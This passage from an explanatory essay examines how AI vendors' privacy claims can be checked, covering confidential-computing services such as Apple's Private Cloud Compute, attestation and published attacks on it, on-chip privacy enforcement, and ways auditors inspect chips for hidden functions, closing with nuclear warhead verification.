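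For the office lights, the designer can do more by having the detector's pin switch the lamp directly and connect to nothing else. No computer then receives the readings, so the employer has no record to search. Anyone who walks past can still see which desks are lit, but they would have to watch all day to learn what they could have read in a log in a few seconds.

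## Servers built to keep nothing

A chatbot needs a computer that receives the user's data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, states that inference needs full access to the input, the output and the weights. The server therefore has to hold the customer's words in readable form, and a long conversation adds several gigabytes of KV cache. Nobody can run such a service on hardware without writable memory, so a vendor who says that its server "cannot keep" data must be making a weaker claim, either that the server erases the data after it replies or that nobody else can read what remains.

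Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would avoid the problem. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference at a useful scale and speed. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) presents an open-source compiler for programs that use this method, but the commercial services described below all decrypt the customer's text before the model processes it.

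### Clearing memory

A computer can free memory without clearing it, and the old contents stay there until something overwrites them. In January 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The flaw let one program read data that another had left in a small, fast memory on the chip, and the researchers used it to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. The makers released or planned fixes for at least some of their products.

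Clearing a chip's memory once takes little time. The TPUv3, a Google AI chip, has 32 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 900 gigabytes a second, so one complete clearing takes about 0.036 seconds. *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026), a paper on private training, gives a figure of 0.3 seconds for the clearing in a training step on eight examples, which is consistent with one clearing per example. The step itself takes about 0.03 seconds for the image-recognition model tested in the paper, so this clearing would make training roughly ten times slower.

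A chat service has an easier job, because it only has to clear one conversation after each reply. At the TPUv3's speed, wiping the three-gigabyte cache of a 10,000-token conversation would take about three milliseconds, which no user would notice. Finding every copy is harder, because parts of the conversation may also be in a network buffer, a crash report or an error log. The customer cannot see whether any of these copies are erased.

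### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers run small AI models themselves and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, a service that Apple introduced in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements:

1. **Stateless computation.** The service uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it after the reply, even for debugging.
2. **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical measures enforce the privacy promises without relying on outside components, such as the load balancers that distribute requests among servers.
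3. **No privileged access.** Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
4. **Non-targetability.** An attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the system broadly.
5. **Verifiable transparency.** Outside researchers can check the protections and confirm that Apple runs the same software they examined.

When a phone sends a request, it leaves anything that identifies the user out of the routing information. It attaches a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without revealing who sent it. The request also passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. Apple's load balancer then offers the phone a small group of servers. Because the load balancer can't identify the user, it can't steer a particular person's requests to a server that an attacker controls.

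The phone checks that Apple has certified each server and that the server is running approved software. It then encrypts the request with those servers' public keys. Only the servers hold the matching private keys needed to decrypt the request, so the load balancer cannot read what it handles. One of the servers decrypts the request and runs the model.

After the reply, the program that ran the model deletes the data. The server also periodically recycles the areas of memory that handled requests, in case the program missed something. Whenever the server's security processor restarts, it creates a new random encryption key for the storage drive and does not save the old one. Old data may remain on the drive, but nobody has the key to decrypt it.

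If a bug leaves a customer's data on the drive, its only protection is that the key is discarded when the server restarts. Data from a request that arrives just after one restart therefore depends on ordinary software for protection until the next. Apple reduces the risk by leaving out tools that administrators normally use, including remote login and general-purpose logging. Only measurements that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave the server. The vendor of the clinic's transcription box could have used the same approach to receive fault reports without receiving the consultations.

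Apple publishes a fingerprint of every version of the server software in a log that it can add to but cannot secretly edit. It promises to release the software itself within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant update comes out, whichever is sooner. A phone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. Researchers may not yet have had a chance to examine the version a phone uses, but Apple could not later hide which version it was. Apple also provides tools for running a simulated server on a Mac and pays rewards for reports of important flaws.

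The published software would be of little use if somebody had altered the server. Apple therefore takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, then seals each server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. The server receives the certificate that phones look for only after these checks. They address the premise that the installed part is the one somebody examined, but users have to trust that Apple and the observer did them properly.

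### How attestation works

Apple built Private Cloud Compute on its own chips. Other companies mostly use commercial *trusted execution environments*, hardware-isolated areas meant to keep the machine's operator from reading their contents. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer running inside a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never receives. Nvidia extends this protection to its graphics processors. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection then covers prompts, the KV cache and the model's answers in the main processor, in the graphics processor and on the links between them.

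A customer somewhere else on the internet needs evidence that the environment is genuine. *Attestation* provides it in three steps.

First, the hardware measures the software as it loads. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. AMD's system uses 48-byte hashes regardless of the program's size, and changing a single character of the program produces a completely different hash. The measurements can cover the startup software, the operating system and the program that runs the model.

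Next, the chip signs a report containing these measurements. Its signing key traces back to the manufacturer, so the customer relies on Intel or AMD rather than the cloud company to vouch for the report. A system with a graphics processor also needs a report from Nvidia's hardware.

The customer's device then checks the signatures and compares the measurements with those of the approved software. It sends data only if they match. Before sending the data, it encrypts it with a public key from the report, and only the measured environment has the corresponding private key.

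*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that attestation proves which code was loaded, not that the code is correct. An approved program could still contain a line that saves every prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge this risk, since the program inside the environment has to decrypt the customer's data and could send it out through its normal connection. They recommend that everyone involved be able to audit the source code. The auditors also need to confirm that the running program comes from that source, for example by compiling it themselves and checking that the result is identical. Otherwise, whoever compiled the program could have added something after the audit.

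Retention and training are therefore gated functions in these systems. The hardware can do both, and the customer relies on the approved program to do neither. In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which it promotes for training and fine-tuning on private data inside a protected environment, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. A hospital might want that for its own model, but customers of an outside AI service cannot infer from "protected hardware" that nobody is training on their data.

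This gate is still much stronger than the passwords on the airport scanners. To start logging prompts, Apple would have to change the server software. The new version would have a different fingerprint, and phones would refuse it until it appeared in the public log. Apple also writes the phone software that makes this check, so it could in principle release an update that skips it. But researchers can examine the phone's software too, and an update sent to millions of people would be hard to keep secret.

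### Private Cloud Compute on other companies' hardware

In June 2026 Apple announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors with TDX. The servers also use Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the five requirements still apply, Apple still controls the software, and phones accept only software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

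Apple no longer makes all the hardware, so it has added checks. It keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. For components that an attacker could use to steal data, the attestation must rely on at least two sources of trust from independent vendors, so a signing key stolen from one manufacturer should not be enough to pass off a fake machine as a real one. The keys that decrypt requests are in a separate virtual machine that takes no input from outside.

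Apple also says it doesn't rely on the trusted execution environment alone. It treats the firmware and operating system beneath the protected virtual machine as software that outsiders should be able to check and that nobody should have privileged access to. This is a sensible precaution, given how often researchers have broken these environments.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the project, likewise describes the platform as meeting Apple's security requirements. But Apple said in its announcement that the service would move gradually towards the complete set of protections over a summer preview period. Early users therefore had somewhat weaker protections than those promised for the finished system.

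### Cohere's encrypted Model Vault

Cohere offers businesses a similar option. Its Model Vault service gives each customer a dedicated copy of Cohere's models, and since September 16, 2026, customers have been able to run that copy in a trusted execution environment at no extra cost. The setup combines Intel's or AMD's protected virtual machines with Nvidia graphics processors. When a virtual machine starts, an Intel service compares its measurements with approved values that Cohere has registered.

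Manoj Govindassamy, who is in charge of serving Cohere's models, told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the verification happens for each request or only at startup. On a server that runs for months, a check at startup gives little evidence about later tampering.

At launch, Cohere had not published the software that serves the models, though it planned to. Until it does, a customer can confirm that the server runs the program Cohere registered but cannot read the program to see whether it keeps logs. An independent audit could partly make up for this. Apple's design is better in this respect because the service's rules require Apple to publish the software.

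OpenAI's existing zero-retention arrangement gives customers less to check, and the company calls it "a clear promise" in its August announcement. According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them.

### Attacks on the protected environments

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracts secrets from Intel's and AMD's latest trusted execution environments. SecurityWeek reported that it also undermines the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, because that attestation relies on the protected virtual machine. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already worked against servers with an older type of memory.

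The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. AMD said it had no plans for a fix because SEV-SNP isn't designed to stop physical attacks, and Intel also said such attacks were out of scope. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory, which the makers can correct only by changing the hardware. Customers who relied on these chips in 2025 therefore cannot expect a software update to fix them.

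In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed another physical attack in *DDRop*. An attacker needs control of the server's software, brief access to the machine, and a device that costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. On Intel's TDX, the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestation reports. The effect on AMD's system was more limited. Both companies acknowledged the findings and again said that attacks requiring physical access were outside their threat models.

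The makers are consistent, but customers may not realise what this exclusion means. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the company that owns the building and the machines usually also runs the cloud software. The design protects against this company as the operator of the software but relies on it not to attack its own hardware. *TEE Anchor* notes that a tightly guarded data centre makes physical attacks harder. That is true for burglars and most employees, but the security doesn't help if the cloud company itself decides to attack the machine or a government forces it to.

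Govindassamy's assurance that "no one", including the cloud provider, can see the data is therefore too strong. A more accurate version would add "unless somebody with access to the machine attacks the hardware". This exception would matter little in practice to most businesses, but it might matter to a defence contractor.

DDRop also matters for Apple, whose service on Google's machines uses TDX. The published result concerns Intel's technology in general and does not show that an attacker could read requests to Apple. If Apple applies its rule about two independent vendors as described, a forged Intel report should not be enough by itself. An attacker would also have trouble directing a chosen person's requests to the compromised server.

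Some attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud operator read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. The operator could also forge attestation reports, and the attack succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD released firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on SEV-SNP with similar results. These attacks are more serious for AMD's claims than the physical ones, because SEV-SNP is supposed to stop a dishonest operator who uses only software.

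Attestation can also succeed while the data goes to the wrong machine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection so that the customer's device checked a genuine server but encrypted its data for a compromised one. The common protocol they studied checks which software is running but not where the server is. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the weakness affects the private AI service that Meta built for WhatsApp. In such an attack, the examined part may be sound, but the safety argument's premise that the data reaches only that part is false.

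### A privacy rule inside the accelerator

Attestation requires somebody to read and understand the approved program. Sanjaya and colleagues propose DataGuard, which puts part of the privacy rule into the accelerator so that nobody has to trust or review the program. DataGuard is meant for training, and it lets the program learn from private data but limits how much the program can reveal about any one person.

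Suppose several hospitals want to help an outside company train a diagnosis model without giving it their patient records. In *federated learning*, the company sends its training program to each hospital. The program trains on the records there and sends back only gradients, which the company combines. A dishonest program could hide patient records in those gradients, and the hospital would struggle to notice.

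The usual defence is *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what leaves. Take two sets of records that differ by one patient. For any particular output, the requirement is:

P(output with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(output without the patient) + δ

The number ε controls the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.3, an output can be at most 1.35 times as likely with the patient's record as without it, apart from that allowance. Someone who sees the output therefore learns little about whether the patient was in the data.

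To meet this limit, the program first shrinks any gradient g whose length exceeds a threshold C, and then adds random noise:

noised gradient = g × min(1, C/‖g‖) + noise

Shrinking the gradient limits the influence of any record, and the noise hides the influence that remains. With ε at 0.3 and δ at 0.00001, the paper's formula for this method sets the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the gradient at about 32 times C, so the company has to combine many contributions to average out the noise and get a useful signal.

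DataGuard lets the program perform any calculation but tracks which results are allowed to leave. The accelerator attaches a one-byte tag to every 512 bytes of data. A special instruction adds the noise and marks the result as noised. Almost every other instruction resets the tag to zero, with an exception for adding noised results together. A second special instruction checks that the gradients were within the threshold and counts the training rounds.

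The round counter is necessary because privacy losses add up. If each round adds a loss of 0.3 and the hospital sets a total budget of 2, the program can send out results from at most six rounds. A program gains nothing by putting raw patient records through the noise instruction, since the records come out noised and use up the same budget.

In simulations of four accelerators, DataGuard slowed training by less than 0.3 per cent and added about 0.01 per cent to the chip's area. That compares well with clearing the memory between examples. Sanjaya and colleagues also considered attestation, but every change to the training program would need a new expert review and signature.

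DataGuard restricts the export of raw data but does not make it impossible. The hospital's management software supplies the noise, sets the limits and blocks data without the right tag, so the hospital controls what can be exported. This suits a hospital that runs somebody else's program on its own machine. It would do little to protect the customer of an online chatbot, because the vendor would own the machine and control the management software.

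### Google's private memory

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on personal data in a hardware-isolated part of its cloud. It made the familiar promise that not even Google could access the data. A review by the security firm NCC Group found that, under certain conditions, timing could be used to identify users whose internet addresses the system was meant to hide. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google considered the risk low because the activity of many users makes the signal hard to pick out.

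Until September 2026, Private AI Compute erased all context at the end of each task. This protected privacy but was inconvenient for users, because someone who looked up assembly instructions through smart glasses would have to start again on a laptop. On September 23, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced lasting memory that works across a user's devices.

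Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google plans to store each user's memory in a separate encrypted database, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the assistant needs the memory, the device will open an encrypted connection to a trusted execution environment. The program there will decrypt the memory, answer the request, save anything new and encrypt the memory again. Devices will first check that the server is running genuine software. Google has published a record of that software and the results of an independent audit.

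Google used to promise that it kept nothing, and now promises that only the user can unlock what it keeps. So the data has to stay secure for years instead of the length of one task. Somebody who copied the encrypted databases could wait for a flaw in the encryption or for a way to get the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers could use the same tactic, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", on stolen model weights.

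A lasting memory could also make a successful attack on the protected environment expose much more. An attacker who broke into a server that kept nothing would get the requests it was processing at the time. If the assistant had a lasting memory, the attacker could also get whatever history the program had decrypted to answer those requests. For someone who asked 20 questions a day, a year's history would cover 7,300 questions. Google could reduce the damage by having the program decrypt only the relevant part of the memory.

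Customer-held keys have one advantage over a promise to delete, because a user can make the stored memory unreadable by destroying every copy of the key, even if Google fails to erase a backup. Apple's servers make their drives unreadable in the same way at each restart, but with customer-held keys the user could decide when to do it. This works only if the approved program never kept a copy of the key or the decrypted text, so somebody still has to inspect that program.

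Google had no past conversations to give a court under the old design, but under the new one it could hand over an encrypted database without the key. To get readable text, a court would have to order the user to unlock the database or order Google to change the program that decrypts it. The changed program would have a new fingerprint, and users' devices should refuse to connect to it unless Google added it to the public record.

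## How auditors can check a chip

A failed test is weak evidence of inability for a chip as well as for an AI model, because nobody can try every input.

### Why testing is not enough

A circuit that takes in two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Most chips also have memory, so the response to one input can depend on all the earlier ones.

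Accidental faults usually cause errors on many different inputs, so factories can catch them by testing a modest selection. A hardware trojan, a hidden and unauthorised change to a chip's circuit, is harder to find because its designer wants the tests to miss it. *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes most trojans as having a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion random numbers a second for a year has about a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting it.

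Almost every chip goes through a *scan test* before it ships. The tester links the chip's registers (its small internal stores) into a chain, loads a pattern of bits and reads out the result produced by the logic between the registers. As bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* explained in 2024, chip makers keep the patterns secret and often block access to the chain afterwards, so customers cannot repeat the test. Even with access, a customer would rely on the chip to test itself. A malicious circuit could detect that a scan was running and output the correct results until it ended.

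An auditor could also compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a chip known to be good. But Wang and colleagues point out that a customer who distrusts the factory has no such reference chip. Unmodified chips also differ slightly from one another, which can hide the effect of a small change.

The auditor therefore has to examine how the chip is built and confirm that the design lacks the function, that the factory followed the design, and that the customer's chip matches the ones that were examined.

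### Proving that data cannot reach the weights

Engineers describe a chip in code. Software converts the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, the drawing that the factory prints. A reviewer can search the code for a radio controller or for a circuit that writes to the weights. Searching works less well for detecting whether a chip can train models, because training shares its circuits with inference.

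A more rigorous method is to prove that certain data has no influence on a certain part of the chip. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, give the standard definition, called non-interference. If c is the customer's data, p is everything else that enters the chip, and w(p, c) is what the weight store ends up containing, the requirement is:

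w(p, c) = w(p, c′) for every p, c and c′

If changing the customer's data never changes the weights, the weights cannot have learned anything from it.

Take a chip whose weight store holds a single bit, w. It has a load line L, a line m that carries new weights from the manufacturer, and an input x for the customer's data. At every tick of the clock, the store updates as follows:

new w = (L AND m) OR (NOT L AND w)

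When L is 1, the store takes the value of m, and when L is 0, it keeps its old value. Suppose two copies of the chip start with the same weight and receive the same L and m but different customer data x. The new weight depends only on L, m and the old weight, which are the same in both copies, so the new weights are also the same. The same reasoning applies at every later tick, so the proof covers every possible x without testing any of them.

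Suppose an engineer adds a maintenance feature that switches L to 1 whenever the customer's input matches a secret code. If w is 0 and m is 1, an input that matches the code changes the weight to 1, and any other input leaves it at 0. The proof fails, even though no wire carries x into the store. *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023) calls this an implicit flow, where data decides whether something else moves, unlike an explicit flow, where the data itself moves. A reviewer who followed only the wires carrying customer data would miss the implicit flow.

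A third version of the chip has a test mode, T, that does connect x to the store:

new w = (T AND x) OR (NOT T AND w)

This chip passes only if the auditor assumes that T is always 0. The strength of the incapability depends on what enforces that assumption. If a blown fuse holds T at 0, the function is disabled. If firmware sets T, the function is merely gated, and the proof is only as reliable as the firmware. An auditor should read the proof's assumptions first, as with a data diode's certificate.

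### Tools for larger designs

Real designs are too large to check by hand. One kind of tool attaches a label to the customer's data and follows the label through a simulation of the chip. *Isadora* (2021) explains that the tool adds a tracking signal for every signal in the design, turns on the tracking signal for the source, and tracks where the label spreads.

The rules for spreading the label affect both false alarms and simulation speed. A simple rule for an AND gate labels the output if either input has a label. In the test-mode example, this would raise a false alarm when T is 0, because T AND x is then 0 whatever x is. A precise rule also looks at the value of the unlabelled input, but this requires more circuitry. On a processor design with 136,000 cells (small standard blocks of logic), Fan and colleagues found that precise rules slowed the simulation 144-fold. Their tool uses precise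 rules only where they prevent false alarms. Across six processor designs, it cut the average slowdown from about 35-fold to 1.8-fold.

A single labelled run covers all possible values of the customer's data, so it is far more powerful than an ordinary test. But it covers only one sequence of the other inputs. If the secret code arrives through one of those inputs, the forbidden path may never open during the simulation.

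A formal proof covers those inputs too. The software builds the two copies of the chip and searches for a proof that they always agree. In *SLED-IFV*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this on Ibex, a small open-source processor, to show that a secret value in memory could not affect which memory addresses a program used. After 12 hours, the prover had found no proof. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 suggest intermediate facts to prove, such as that the control circuits of the two copies stay synchronized, and the prover finished in 56 seconds.

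The language model in this method doesn't have to be reliable, because the prover checks every suggestion. A wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false certificate. Dai and colleagues also gave the prover versions of the designs with deliberate leaks, to confirm that it would report the leaks. Auditors should ask for the same check, since a badly set-up proof can succeed because it tests nothing.

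Ibex is tiny compared with an AI chip, but an auditor may only need to analyse the circuits that can affect the weight store. A model in read-only memory should have no write circuit to analyse. A chip with loadable weights is harder to check because, even if x never reaches w inside the chip, the host computer can train on the customer's data and send the result in through m. The proof would still be correct, because it treats m as an independent input.

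A person detector's output has to depend on the picture, so non-interference is the wrong requirement for it. The auditor can instead try to prove that the picture affects nothing outside the sensor except the output pin, and then calculate how much information the pin can carry.

### Getting hold of the design

An auditor needs the chip's design to do any of this, and chip companies guard their designs closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how rival states could check each other's AI chips. It suggests open-source components, a designer and factory that the inspecting side trusts, or technology that analyses a secret design without revealing it. That technology has to run on hardware the inspectors already trust, so they would need another way to establish trust in that hardware first.

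Much research on chip security assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. A customer who doubts the vendor's claims cannot assume the designer is honest. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would then have to check both that the design has no back doors and that the chip matches the design. They also warn that a chip could contain a decoy, a well-known and carefully reviewed security block that isn't properly connected to the rest of the chip.

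Auditors also need to check that the layout matches the reviewed code. Repeating the conversion from code to layout takes a lot of computing power, since a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice. Auditors can instead work backwards from the layout to the circuit, as chip companies already do in patent disputes and when investigating failures.

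### Photographing the circuit

Many chip companies send their layouts to factories they don't own. A design review done before manufacturing cannot catch changes made there, so auditors have to examine the finished chip to find them.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on four real chips. The team needed chips that differed from their layouts, but it could not alter finished silicon. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, one member changed the layouts instead, and the others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. Each layout had ten changes, of which four involved additional logic cells and six involved replaced ones.

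The searchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures of the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the layout. The table gives process size in nanometres (nm), a rough measure of how small a chip's features are.

| Process size | Cells | Area | Additional cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
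|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The 517 false alarms are few enough for a person to check individually. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The team hoped that a better microscope, a clean room and better software would catch such changes.

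In March 2026, a second group re-examined the same pictures and found that some cells with different functions look the same, or almost the same, from the back (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*). Better equipment may not solve this problem. The 28 nm chip's cell library had five pairs that their method could not tell apart at all. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and the 65 nm library had only near matches. Puschner and colleagues had chosen their replacements at random, but an attacker who knew the library could choose a look-alike, which this inspection would miss.

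Dorschel and colleagues also improved the detection software, which then found all 24 original replacements, including the three the first team had missed. But it raised more than 5,000 false alarms at 65 nm. The results for look-alike cells apply only to pictures of this kind. A more expensive technique that reveals the chemical treatment of the silicon might distinguish the cells, and electrical tests might expose some of the changes. The group worked with layouts and existing pictures and did not manufacture an altered chip.

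Designers can remedy this by leaving the nine affected cell types out of new chips. In a 28 nm design, doing so increased area by 0.013 per cent and power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design. The remedy doesn't help with chips that already exist. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alikes to be more common at the smaller process sizes used for AI chips, though they base this on only one 28 nm library.

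How much this matters for an incapability claim depends on what an attacker would have to change. Adding a radio or a large memory takes thousands of extra cells, and the 2023 team found every extra cell it was looking for. But switching a disabled test mode back on might take only one changed cell. Auditors can therefore verify more easily that a finished chip lacks a function than that the function is present but disabled.

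### Wiring and large chips

The pictures in both studies show the cells but not the wiring above them. On Taalas's HC1, the chip with a language model built into its circuits, the wiring distinguishes one model from another. Pictures from the back might show how much writable memory the chip has, but an auditor would also have to examine the metal layers to find out which weights it contains.

Auditors can check a chip by having a laboratory remove its layers one at a time and photograph each. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and the largest AI chips measure about 800 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28 nm study, photographing just the lowest layer of a chip that size would take one microscope almost three and a half years.

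Baker and colleagues suggest doing the work in parallel, with a different copy of the chip for each layer and many electron beams at once. This would use up more chips and require much more equipment. Inspectors could save most of that effort by examining only the relevant part, such as a security block. A data-protection auditor could examine only the weight store and the circuits connected to it, but would first have to establish that the rest of the chip contains no second store.

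### How many chips to destroy

This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors have to examine a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors do this with a small number of chips to confirm that factories are following an approved design.

If a fraction p of the chips is altered and the laboratory examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

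1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of chips are altered and the laboratory examines 300, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only one chip in 10,000 is altered, the chance falls to 3 per cent, and the laboratory would have to destroy about 30,000 chips to raise it to 95 per cent again. In a batch of 10,000 chips with exactly one altered, it would have to destroy 9,500. *Design for Assurance* (2023) makes the same objection to destructive inspection in general, which can miss a few altered chips in a large batch.

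The formula holds only if the laboratory always recognises an altered chip. If it recognises only half of them, as with the replaced cells at 28 nm, the chance of detecting an altered chip in a sample of 300, when 1 per cent are altered, drops from 95 to 78 per cent. If the change is invisible to the microscope, the chance is zero however many chips the laboratory destroys. One microscope would also need 450 days to examine 300 chips of one square millimetre, at 36 hours each.

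The auditor has to pick the sample, preferably from chips already delivered to customers, since a dishonest vendor would hand over good ones.

Sampling is much better at detecting changes to many chips than a change to one. A factory prints all the chips in a production run from the same masks, so a change to the masks affects every chip, and inspecting one is enough if the change is visible. A vendor secretly collecting data from all its customers would probably have to alter most of its chips, which would make it easy to catch. But someone spying on a single hospital needs only one altered chip, which they could swap in during delivery. Testing other chips from the same run would not reveal it.

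### Infrared inspection

The hospital needs a way to examine its chip without destroying it. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes one that uses an ordinary digital camera. Silicon blocks visible light but starts to let infrared through at a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres, and camera sensors can still detect light slightly beyond that. Huang removed the camera's infrared-blocking filter, shone infrared light through the back of a chip and photographed the reflection from the lowest layer of metal.

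This method works on a chip already soldered to a circuit board, as long as its package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Two common types of package do so, the wafer-level packages widespread in phones and the flip-chip packages that hold larger processors. A chip sealed in black plastic can't be inspected this way. Many data-centre chips also have a heat sink on top that someone would have to remove.

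The sharpest pictures in the paper are about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, and a logic gate on a 28 nm chip is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so auditors cannot see what an individual gate does. They can count and measure memory blocks, converters and connection pads. Even on the most modern chips, they can use the pictures to determine the size of a memory to within a few rows.

The method is useful for checking claims about retention and training. The 80-kilobyte record of a zeroth-order training run, for example, needs about 640,000 bits of storage. A hidden memory of that size would stand out if the auditor knew what the chip should look like. Huang therefore recommends the method mainly for chips with open designs.

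Auditors need both pictures and self-tests to detect small changes. A self-test can check the logic in detail, but a trojan can fake the answers if it has extra gates to recognise the test and produce the right responses. The pictures limit how many extra gates there can be. If the test is complicated enough that faking it would take more gates than this limit, a correct answer is good evidence that the logic is genuine.

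By 2024, Huang had built a machine that photographs a whole chip in infrared within minutes. On a 130 nm chip, it has a reasonable chance of counting every gate. On a 22 nm chip, it can rule out an addition of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit. Smaller additions could escape notice, so the self-test would have to be harder to fake, and harder still on the most advanced chips. Nobody has yet proved how much logic a trojan needs to fool a given test, so Huang describes the result as high confidence rather than certainty. Some trojans change only the chemical treatment of the transistors, which infrared can't show, so the method relies on the self-test to catch them.

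Huang intends the technique for small security chips that store passwords and keys, where a 22 or 28 nm process is fast enough. It also requires manufacturers to polish the backs of their chips and publish the test patterns they now keep secret. Attestation works over the internet and needs no camera, but it identifies a chip by its secret key and provides no information about its circuits.

High-energy X-rays can show individual transistors without destroying the chip, but only a few laboratories have a suitable source, and a scan of 20 cubic micrometres takes about three hours. The owner would also have to send the chip away and trust everybody who handled it on the way back.

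### Checking a nuclear warhead without seeing it

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. A treaty might require a country to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads, and inspectors would want to confirm that the objects presented are real warheads. They could measure the radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal how the weapon is built, which every nuclear state keeps secret.

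The proposed solution is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the warhead, analyses the result internally and shows only "pass" or "fail". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains why both sides have to trust it. The host country needs to know that the device won't leak the measurement, and the inspectors need to know that it has no hidden switch that would let the host pass off a fake warhead as genuine. Each side therefore has reason to suspect a device that the other built.

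By 2019, about thirty years of research had not produced a warhead verification system that satisfied both sides. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the United States once approved a barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors could not check that the barrier was genuine. Most designers had aimed for simplicity, yet one American system used five computers and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Nobody could realistically prove that either system was free of hidden functions.

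Kütt and Glaser built their barrier around an Apple IIe, a computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors, so both sides can check what every transistor does. The processor is also too limited for anyone to hide much in it. Its designers are very unlikely to have planted a back door for warhead inspections, because they designed it in the 1970s, before anyone had thought of using it for that purpose.

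The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It compares the count in each group, M, with the count for a known genuine object, T:

χ² = the sum of (M − T)² / T over the 12 groups

A small total means the two objects match. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the "genuine" object and added a weak caesium-137 source to make the "fake". They measured each 150 times, and the scores clearly separated the two. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes more memory to run.

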